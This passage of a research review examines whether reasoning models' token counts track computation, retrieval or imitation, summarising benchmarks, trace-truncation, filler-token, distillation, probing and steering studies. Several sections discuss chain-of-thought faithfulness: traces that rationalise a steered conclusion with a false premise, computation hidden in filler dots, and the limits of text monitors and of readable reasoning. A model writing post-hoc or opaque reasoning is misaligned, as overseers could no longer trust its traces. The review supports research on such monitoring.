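| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
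| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0%, 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |

Token counts rose with difficulty level for every model, but between "normal" and "hard" GPT-5's rose by only 15 per cent and Qwen's by 2 per cent, while their accuracy fell to almost zero. The levels are also a flawed measure of search, because larger grids take more tokens to describe and fill in, just as more discs take more moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

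Researchers can avoid this by scoring each puzzle by how much work a solving program has to do. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues did so for logic-grid puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (2025). They counted each puzzle's possible arrangements and the conflicts, or dead ends, that an automatic solver hit, and found that the models' accuracy fell sharply as either number grew. Two puzzles with the same grid have equally long answers but can differ greatly in conflicts. If a model's traces were longer for the puzzle with more conflicts, that would be evidence of search, because the length of the answer could not explain the difference. The model might still be reacting to some visible sign of a hard puzzle, such as a shortage of direct clues.

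Berdoz and colleagues also examined what the extra tokens contained. They used other language models to split traces into individual claims and link each claim to the ones it followed from, then checked the claims against the puzzle. Longer traces contained more checking relative to the claims that led to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). The same model could solve the same puzzle fairly directly in one trace and after many detours in another. In a manual check of 200 extracted inferences, only 75.5 per cent were fully correct. Still, the finding suggests that part of the rise in token counts reflects how much a model verifies its answers rather than how many steps it needs to find them.

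### Shorter failures on harder problems

On problems that a model cannot solve, token counts may fall as difficulty rises. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 113 mathematical problems, almost all unsolved, into four levels. A program can check the answer to each problem. Level 0 contains ten problems that people have solved, level 1 those that known techniques would probably solve, and level 3 those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. The table gives average tokens, in thousands, on failed attempts only.

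| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

For the first three models, failed attempts got steadily shorter as the level rose. The largest drop was from level 0 to level 1, but each of these models failed only seven problems at level 0, so the average for that level is imprecise. Between levels 1 and 3 the drop was 10 to 18 per cent. Kimi K2.6 did not follow the pattern, and GLM 5.1 followed it only partly. The researchers who built the benchmark assigned the levels by judgement and describe them as a guide, not a precise score.

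Wang and colleagues think the models give up sooner on harder problems. In the traces of three open models, which they could read, they counted words that signal a change of approach. These words appeared 1.04 times per thousand tokens in GLM 5.1's traces at level 0 and 3.00 times at level 3, and they also became more frequent in the other two models' traces as problems got harder. In one trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it was going to fail and then submitted a guess. The length of a failed trace therefore measures how long a model persists, which need not increase with the work a solution would take.

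Failures also distort averages that include them. In this benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens when it was right and 63,000 when it was wrong, and the other six models for which Wang and colleagues report this comparison also wrote more when they were wrong. If a model kept those two averages at every difficulty level while its accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, its overall average would rise from about 32,400 tokens to about 55,300, even though neither its successful nor its failed attempts got longer. The same problem arose when Siegler averaged children's response times over different strategies. Part of the rise in the logic-puzzle table could come from the growing share of failures, so an analysis of slopes should keep right and wrong answers separate.

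### Known problems and altered ones

Famous puzzles allow a more direct test of whether trace length depends on steps or familiarity. One old puzzle has a farmer who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with room in the boat for only one of them at a time. The solution takes seven crossings, and many texts contain it. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, but the puzzle still looks like the famous one. Questions of fact are another useful case, because they involve recall and no intermediate steps. The two explanations make these predictions:

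| Problem | If length follows steps | If length follows unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | Short | Short |
| Obscure fact | Short | Long |
| Famous puzzle | Long | Short |
| Famous puzzle, altered so that the answer is immediate | Short | Long |
| New puzzle with as many steps as the famous one | Long | Long |

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025), Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that some early reasoning models wrote hundreds of tokens about 2+3 and solved it several times before answering. Almost any model can recall the answer, so the token count does not measure how many steps the problem needs. De Varda and colleagues would call part of this length a floor that applies to every problem, but the repeated solutions go well beyond restating the question.

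In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Chenrui Fan and colleagues removed information from mathematical questions so that no answer could be computed. Reasoning models wrote much longer traces for these questions than for the complete ones. The altered questions require fewer steps, since a solver only has to notice that something is missing, so the result is evidence that length doesn't simply follow the number of steps. It doesn't show that familiarity is the cause, because a model may instead be searching for an answer that doesn't exist. A person could also spend longer on an impossible problem than on a possible one.

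Changing the numbers or names in a known problem keeps the number of steps the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with school mathematics questions and found that small numerical changes or an irrelevant clause could lower models' accuracy. Such a drop suggests that the models relied partly on the familiar wording. Comparing trace lengths on questions a model still answers correctly would show whether the unfamiliar versions also take more tokens.

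Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCoRE*, built questions with a known number of steps, from 2 to 11, using random combinations of familiar things. A program places people, animals or objects in a scene, derives facts from rules, and gives the model just enough of those facts to work out the arrangement. In one kind of scene, six places can be filled in about 6 × 10^16 ways, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular question before. Output length followed difficulty more closely in reasoning models than in standard models, as one would expect if reasoning models worked through the steps in their traces.

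The difficulty score in Zhan and colleagues' study depends partly on how complex the required knowledge is and how complete the given information is. Models also did worse on rare scenes, such as six places arranged in a hexagon, than on common ones, such as three rows of two, and they made more mistakes about uncommon objects. A longer trace on a harder question could therefore reflect more steps, less familiar knowledge, or both. The questions have separate labels for the number of steps, the scene, and the objects, so a researcher could compare trace lengths between common and rare scenes on questions with the same number of steps.

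## Experiments that shorten, replace or imitate reasoning traces

Wick changed the displays that models had to search and counted the tokens they wrote. Experimenters can also keep the problem fixed and change the reasoning trace. If a model needs the tokens it writes, it should do worse when they cut the trace short or replace it with irrelevant text. If the token count only reflects a habit learned from written solutions, training on such solutions should be enough to reproduce it.

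### Cutting traces off

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, cut off models' reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and used the option the model then rated most probable as its answer. If a run had already finished, they kept its answer. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

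| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No cut-off | 76.8% |

After allowing for lucky guesses, Qwen could answer about 45 per cent of the questions, which have up to ten options each, without a trace, either by recall or by computation within a single pass through the network. The other 26 percentage points came only with the trace, so immediate retrieval doesn't explain them. Slow recall might, because writing about a topic can bring up a fact that the question alone does not.

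Carlon and colleagues also replaced the partial trace with an equally long one from a different question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen and by 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less. A trace from another question can steer the model toward a wrong option, so the 18-point drop is probably larger than the original trace's contribution. But since every substitute lowered accuracy, the original trace gave these models more than the extra processing that any tokens would have allowed.

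Generating more tokens often did not correct a mistake. When the researchers let Qwen continue from points where its answer was wrong, 36 to 56 per cent of the continuations kept the same wrong answer, depending on the conditions.

### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

Most studies of brevity plot a model's final accuracy against the length of its finished traces. Suppose two runs follow the same argument and reach the right answer at token 300, but one stops at token 400 and the other keeps checking until token 2,000. The first looks five times as efficient, but if both were cut off at token 350, they would be equally accurate.

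Carlon and colleagues ran each question under two conditions and compared the runs after the same number of tokens. They also recorded which runs had finished by then, because a difference between two unfinished runs cannot be due to one of them having stopped.

When the prompt included Qwen's token limit, its typical trace was 12 to 17 per cent shorter. Accuracy at any given cut-off hardly changed, changing by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. The size of the stated limit had little effect on trace length. On 198 graduate-level science questions, raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Sternberg used payoffs to make people answer as fast as they could, but stating a limit did not make Qwen use as few tokens as it could.

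An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early answer worked better, cutting the median trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Part of the gain came from runs that had finished, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which both runs were unfinished, which suggests that the instruction changed the reasoning itself, at least early on. At 2,048 tokens the researchers could no longer detect a clear gain.

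The effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly changed when they stopped. Hu and Wang had found that this setting barely changed trace length on simple tasks, but on these harder questions the length often changed with effort. Low-effort and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate when they finished than high-effort runs cut off at the same length. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent.

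High effort could still do better if the researchers let it finish. The finished lower-effort runs also made more very confident mistakes. The network gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21 to 36 per cent of them, compared with 0.2 to 11.7 per cent of the high-effort runs that the researchers cut off.

The effort setting mainly changes when the model stops reasoning. Neither retrieval nor faster computation explains its effect well. Stopping later can add tokens without adding steps towards the answer, as can the checking that Berdoz and colleagues found in longer traces.

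### Training on another problem's trace

Valmeekam and colleagues, whose maze model learned to write out A* searches, also trained a version on data in which each maze kept its own correct path but the trace before it came from a different maze. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. The table shows the share of new mazes each model solved after training on Wilson mazes.

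| Training examples | Small model, Wilson mazes | Small model, drunkard's-walk mazes | Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | Qwen3-8B, drunkard's-walk mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 61.5% |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 0% | 100% | 53.4% |
| Another maze's trace, then path | 83.3% | 11.7% | 98.0% | 38.1% |

When trained on irrelevant traces, the small model did as well as when trained on correct ones, though none of the traces it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was given. After further training by reinforcement learning, the version trained on irrelevant traces solved 99.5 per cent of Wilson mazes, compared with 89.6 per cent for the version trained on correct ones. The test mazes were new, so the model could not have retrieved their paths and must have computed them by some process other than the one its traces described.

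Qwen3-8B learned to solve almost every Wilson maze when trained on paths alone. Adding irrelevant traces to the training did not help on these mazes, and it made the model worse on unfamiliar ones. Valmeekam and colleagues compare the model trained with traces to the untrained model, which solved 1.3 per cent. This makes the results look more striking than they are, because the fair comparison is with the model trained only on paths.

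Two of the maze researchers also worked on *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which found a different result for arithmetic. Its word problems come from a program that records which quantities each answer depends on, so the program can check every step of a trace. A problem might state how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs each has, then ask for the total number of organs. The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15 per cent of the time.

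| Training examples | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct trace, first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Correct trace, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Another problem's trace | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
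| Another problem's trace, with the same number of operations | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% |

Here an irrelevant trace was worse than none. A trace with the right number of operations did not help either, so there was no benefit from length without the right content. The models that learned from irrelevant traces still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably because a single pass through the network can carry out a few steps in sequence. For longer problems, the model had to write down the intermediate results.

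The model did not have to write its traces legibly. When their openings were scrambled, none of the traces passed the check, but the model was still far more accurate than one with no trace. The scrambled text still contained the right names and values, and the later sentences were intact. Even the model that learned from correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a right answer. This happened for 0.5 per cent of its right answers to 15-operation problems and 31.6 per cent of those to 23-operation problems.

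Nobody has established why irrelevant traces helped on mazes but not in arithmetic. One possible reason is that the network must solve the word problems in sequence, because each quantity depends on earlier ones, but may be able to examine many parts of a maze at once. The maze results still show that a long trace can accompany computation without recording it, and the arithmetic results show that longer problems can require a trace with relevant content.

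### Learning from wrong answers

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the written outputs of a teacher model, usually discarding traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether discarding them matters. They had a teacher attempt 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each, then trained some students only on the 22,222 correct attempts and others only on the 25,778 wrong ones.

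On mathematical tests, the student models trained only on attempts with wrong answers achieved 94.7 per cent of the improvement that correct attempts produced. *Shape of Thought* (2025) likewise found that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training material than human-written traces.

Retrieval does not explain these gains. A student that memorised the wrong answers should have done worse on the questions it had trained on, but the 4-billion-parameter student improved on them by about 21 points. Training on 500 questions with 128 attempts each also worked about as well as training on 16,000 questions with four attempts each. Yu and colleagues conclude that students learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem down and continuing step by step, which amounts to learning a procedure. However, a trace with a wrong final answer may contain one mistake among many sound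 steps, so training on it is a much milder intervention than giving a model a trace from another problem.

### Rows of dots

Replacing the trace with meaningless text tests whether extra passes through the network help on their own. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use rows of dots in place of written steps. The models needed special training, and the dots helped only on problems whose parts a network can work on simultaneously. A year earlier, Tamera Lanham and colleagues had found that a commercial model gained nothing from dots.

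Some newer models gain from them without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, or sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", between a question and its answer and did not allow the models to write any reasoning. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died | 54% to 72% | not reported |
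| Add two recalled facts | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name the model has to recall, such as that of a capital city | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

The equations are the best evidence of computation, because the question supplies every value and the model has no stored fact to recall. Brauer and colleagues also copied the network's internal state at the dots from a run on one question into a run on another. On the task with one recalled fact, the second run then gave the first question's answer in 13 per cent of cases. The network's state at the dots therefore carried information about the particular question, although the dots looked the same for every question.

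If every question comes with 100 dots, the token count is the same for easy and hard questions. An analyst might take this constant count as evidence of retrieval, even though the network solved equations while processing the dots.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler on 13 models and found accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. Fibonacci numbers slightly improved one model's multiplication accuracy, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it almost to zero, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. Written reasoning still worked better than any filler.

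In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading the question, and the gain from filler remained. The model could not have worked on the question at those positions, so neither retrieval nor computation there explains the gain. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

Dots also have a theoretical limit. To solve the parity problem, a model that writes out its running answer needs a trace proportional to the length of the string. Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer restricted to dots would need a trace that grows faster than any fixed power of that length. Dots give the network more passes, but they don't record intermediate results as text that later passes can use.

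### Copying a human-like profile

DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlate with human response times, and Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learn this pattern from texts in which harder problems have longer solutions. Distillation can partly test this, because student models learn from traces that are already longer for problems people find harder.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, made this comparison with 14 models on six of the tasks that de Varda and colleagues used. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to a man who tried to copy the walk of the people of Handan, failed, and forgot his own.

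| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six students trained on R1's traces | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| The same six before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The six models had already learned to follow instructions before distillation. Hu and colleagues asked them to think step by step and counted all the tokens they wrote. Distillation made the models more accurate but less human-like in how they spread tokens over problems. Their average token count came close to that of their teacher, R1, but they did not write the most on the same problems. The correlation between a student's pattern of token use and R1's was only 0.32, slightly lower than the 0.39 before distillation.

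Hu and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of training assign credit. Reinforcement learning rewards R1 for whole attempts that succeed, so R1 should keep producing long traces mainly on problems that need them. A student model learns to predict every token of its teacher's text, so padding counts as much as the useful steps.

They also report that distillation multiplied verbosity, measured as a model's average token count divided by its accuracy, by about 2.44. This factor is the slope of a line through the origin, fitted to the models' verbosity after distillation against their verbosity before it. They conclude that students inflate their output by a fixed factor regardless of how complex a problem is.

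That conclusion cannot be right for individual problems. These correlations also use logarithms, so multiplying every token count by the same factor would leave them unchanged, as with the effort setting. If distillation had done only that, the students' correlation would have stayed at 0.53. It dropped to 0.34, so distillation must have lengthened some traces proportionally more than others, and the factor describes only model averages.

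The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the copying hypothesis, in which exposure to traces with the right lengths is enough to produce the right profile. Retrieval does not explain the students' answers well either, because the students became more accurate on a wide range of problems. They seem to have learned steps from the teacher without learning when to use fewer of them.

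However, a failed imitation does not show that imitation must fail. The small maze model learned only by imitating written searches, yet the lengths of its traces on familiar mazes were in almost the right order. It trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of one kind of problem, whereas R1's students were tested on tasks that may have been unlike their training questions. Pylyshyn pointed out that a person who knows how long a journey takes can reproduce its duration without travelling. A developer could presumably train a model to match human times directly.

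V3, which lacked R1's reasoning training, already had a correlation of 0.56, and that training added only 0.08. The result therefore also doesn't show that a human-like profile comes from reinforcement learning, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The measurements differ too, because the researchers counted only the reasoning of the students but the whole output of the other small models. Each model answered each problem only once, whereas averaging over many runs had improved the match in Arthur's study, so some of the students' poor match may be noise in longer traces.

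### Making traces longer

A model can also write far more than a problem requires, as reasoning models did on Fan and colleagues' questions with missing information. Models not trained for reasoning wrote shorter replies and pointed out the missing information sooner. Fan and colleagues also reported that distillation passes this tendency to student models, so here imitation did transfer a pattern of response lengths, though an unhelpful one. Neither retrieval nor computation explains the extra length well. Models probably keep writing because training on problems that all have answers gives them no reason to stop and object.

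Puduppully and colleagues deliberately trained a model to produce unnecessary tokens, using traces that worked out every quantity in a problem, whether or not the question needed it. On 15-operation problems, the model then calculated an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unneeded quantities available. A model trained on minimal traces also followed a known procedure, but it calculated almost no unneeded quantities.

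Even the model with minimal traces did not fully adapt to the question. When the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes still worked towards the original one. The share of correct answers that included unneeded steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent on problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent when the text contained more distracting information. The extra tokens recorded real calculations that were irrelevant to the answer.

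Forcing a model to reason for longer can sometimes improve its accuracy. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever their model tried to end its trace, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The model is unlikely to have retrieved ready answers to problems it had just got wrong, though the extra text might have prompted it to recall a useful method.

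Developers can also make the reward depend on trace length. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck put a target length in the prompt and reduced the reward in proportion to how far the trace missed it. If that training works, the token count mostly reflects the requested length. A more common idea is to penalize every token, and a simple calculation shows how this affects token counts across problems.

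Suppose the chance that a model has found the right answer after n tokens is 1 − exp(−n/d), where d is the difficulty of the problem. If a right answer earns 1 and each token costs λ, the expected reward is 1 − exp(−n/d) − λn. This is highest at

n = d × ln(1/(λd)),

provided that λd is less than 1. On harder problems, the model does best to answer at once. With λ at 1/2,000, the best lengths are:

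| Difficulty d | Best length in tokens | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 200 | 461 | 90% |
| 400 | 644 | 80% |
| 800 | 733 | 60% |
| 1,600 | 357 | 20% |
| 2,000 or more | 0 | 0% |

The model's token count rises with difficulty and then falls, even though it computes in the same way on every problem. Halving the penalty per token moves the peak to problems twice as hard. With no penalty, the best policy is to write up to the limit on every problem, so token count doesn't vary with difficulty. The decline resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that failed attempts were shorter on harder unsolved problems, although a model could also stop early on those problems for other reasons.

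## Measurements inside the network

When a model solves equations while processing rows of dots, its token count doesn't reflect that work. Researchers with access to the network can look for it in the hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that the network holds for a token after each layer. Each layer adds new values to these numbers, and the final numbers determine the probabilities of the next token.

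### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Taufeeque and colleagues read a Sokoban agent's plan with a probe, a formula fitted to the network's internal state. To read a language model's current answer the same way, researchers run the model on many multiple-choice questions, record its hidden states and final choices, and fit a probe to predict the choices from the hidden states. They then apply the probe at every point in traces it was not fitted to.

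Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Their probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens so far, because a simpler probe that saw only one token did little better than guessing. They compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the trace off and made the model choose an option at once, much as Carlon and colleagues did. In the other method, a second language model, the monitor, read the unfinished trace and reported which option, if any, the text had reached.

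On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling knowledge, the probe and the forced answers matched R1's final choice with high accuracy from early in the trace, long before the monitor did. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

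One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". From the first step of the trace, the probe gave more than 90 per cent probability to the option that R1 eventually chose. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and then went through all four options three times. Since the probe could predict the answer before R1 wrote these passages, their token count is poor evidence of computation. The early answer does not prove retrieval either, because R1 could have worked it out within its layers while reading the question.

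A confident early reading can be wrong. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent for an answer that was correct only in an older version of the language. At step 38 the trace turned to the newer version, and the text and the probe both switched to another option. In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Remarks such as "wait" and changes of approach were less than half as frequent in those traces as in the others (0.020 per step compared with 0.045), which suggests that they usually accompany real uncertainty.

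Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. R1 therefore wrote about two thirds of its tokens on those questions after the probe could already read its answer. In smaller models trained on R1's traces, the probe could read the answer to the same kind of question only later. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A question that one model can answer at once may therefore require written work from another.

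### What a probe may be detecting

A trace that compares several options names them, and just before each name appears, the hidden state must contain what the network needs to write it. A probe might therefore detect the next name rather than a settled answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on invented reasoning problems with several candidate answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, their probe was at chance 16 tokens before the model first named its answer in the conclusion. Its accuracy was 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before.

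They then looked at 353 correct solutions in which the model had named a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, they fitted one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer:

| Model | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

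The chance level for the next name is higher because a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would have one fewer candidate to choose from. The Llama figures come from 308 solutions by that model. The final answer was barely detectable in either model, even though the same kind of probe recovered an artificial answer signal the researchers had planted at the same positions.

This result doesn't overturn the findings of Boppana and colleagues. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that used the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. The model, task and probe all differed from the first experiment, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. To show that an answer is settled, an experimenter should probe for both the final answer and the next name on her own problems.

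Results on problems that have to be solved step by step support the same caution. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that the exact answer could be read from the model's hidden states only after the model had counted all the digits in a parity problem, or followed a complete path or cycle in a graph task. Earlier hidden states contained a rough signal of the answer, which was less accurate than the model's answers without a trace. The late parity answer fits the theorem of Amiri and colleagues that the trace has to grow with the length of the string.

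A probe's score also depends on where in the trace it is placed. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. But by then the hidden states may contain information copied from the text the model has just written, so a high score there cannot show that the model decided before writing the trace.

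### Changing the hidden state

Information that a probe can read may not affect what the model writes. Researchers test whether it does by altering the hidden state, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. In steering, they shift the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with one answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes such an experiment on two Gemma 2 models. In one example, a model had to judge a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without intervention, it wrote a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed its hidden states towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. The text still looked like an argument, but the intervention had determined the conclusion and the model had supplied a false premise to fit it.

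Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could read the decision before the model generated its answer, and in some cases before it wrote the first reasoning token. Steering against the decision reversed it in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. Steering also made the models deliberate for longer on the same problem, so the extra tokens could not have come from the problem's size or difficulty.

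Steering can show that a direction changes an answer, but it does not show that the network normally uses that direction. Strong enough steering may produce the answer in a way the network never does on its own. Han and colleagues also tried interventions, but these failed the checks they had set beforehand, so they drew no causal conclusion from them.

Copying a hidden state from one run to another is a more natural test, because the network itself produced the state. When Brauer and colleagues copied the states at the dots, the answer sometimes changed.

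### Steps that leave no tokens

Asking a model to answer immediately shows how much it can do without a trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports accuracy with and without written reasoning on four kinds of question:

| Questions | Gemma 2 2B, no trace | Gemma 2 2B, trace | Gemma 2 9B, no trace | Gemma 2 9B, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 73.1% | 77.2% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
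| Logical deduction | 62.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% | 89.6% |
| Social questions | 78.6% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 67.2% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 89.0% |

Writing out its reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by 24 points on logical deduction and by almost nothing on anachronisms. The traces it wrote for anachronisms therefore contributed little, whatever their length. The smaller model gained nothing on logical deduction, so writing out reasoning helps only a model that can carry out the steps.

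*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested models on path-finding problems on graphs, where the experimenter can set how many steps ahead a solver has to plan. The models had to answer in a single pass through the network and were trained only on whether the final answer was right. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to plan up to three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Once a model had learned a strategy for five steps, it could carry it out for up to eight.

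A token count leaves out all of these steps. Suppose one model writes down the result of every step, at ten tokens each, while another takes five steps within the network before writing a result of the same length. On a 20-step problem, the first writes 200 tokens and the second writes 40. Their slopes are ten and two tokens per step, although both take the same 20 steps. On problems of up to five steps, the second model could answer without writing a trace, and its flat token count would look like retrieval.

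The number of steps a model can take without writing them down also depends on its training. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports that an additional training objective let models take at least five times as many of these steps as before. A limit measured on one model therefore may not apply to another.

The architecture sets a firmer limit on how much a network can compute without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a network can perform without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. A model that reliably solves a problem needing a longer sequence of operations than the bound allows must have written some of its work down. But a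 trained model may use only a small part of the depth that its architecture allows, so a problem below the bound may still require written steps.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

Every token passes through all the layers, but the network may arrive at some predictions sooner than others. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the network's final readout step to the hidden state after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped there.

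Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used it to measure effort per token. They measured how much the provisional prediction after each layer differed from the final one, on a scale where zero means the two probability distributions are identical. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which this difference falls to 0.5 or less. They call it a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15 per cent of the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network such as gpt-oss-120b. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

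In one response, words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, settled in earlier layers once it had appeared in the text, as one would expect if the network had to work out the number the first time and could copy it later.

To compare the ratio with token count, Chen and colleagues ran eight versions of reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups, from the lowest ratio to the highest, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for token count and for several measures of the model's confidence. The average correlations over the 32 combinations of model and question set were:

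| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Best confidence measure | 0.605 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

The ratio predicted accuracy somewhat better than length did. Their correlations with accuracy have opposite signs, but they differ less in strength. Short responses were usually the accurate ones, so reversing the sign of the token count gives a correlation of 0.594. Each correlation uses only five points, so a value of 0.687 for a single combination is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.98. Two of the 32 correlations for the ratio were negative. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 weakened the relation.

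The negative correlation doesn't show that length is a poor measure of effort, because accuracy measures whether effort succeeded, not how much there was. If a model writes more on harder questions and gets more of them wrong, long responses will tend to be wrong even when every token is useful.

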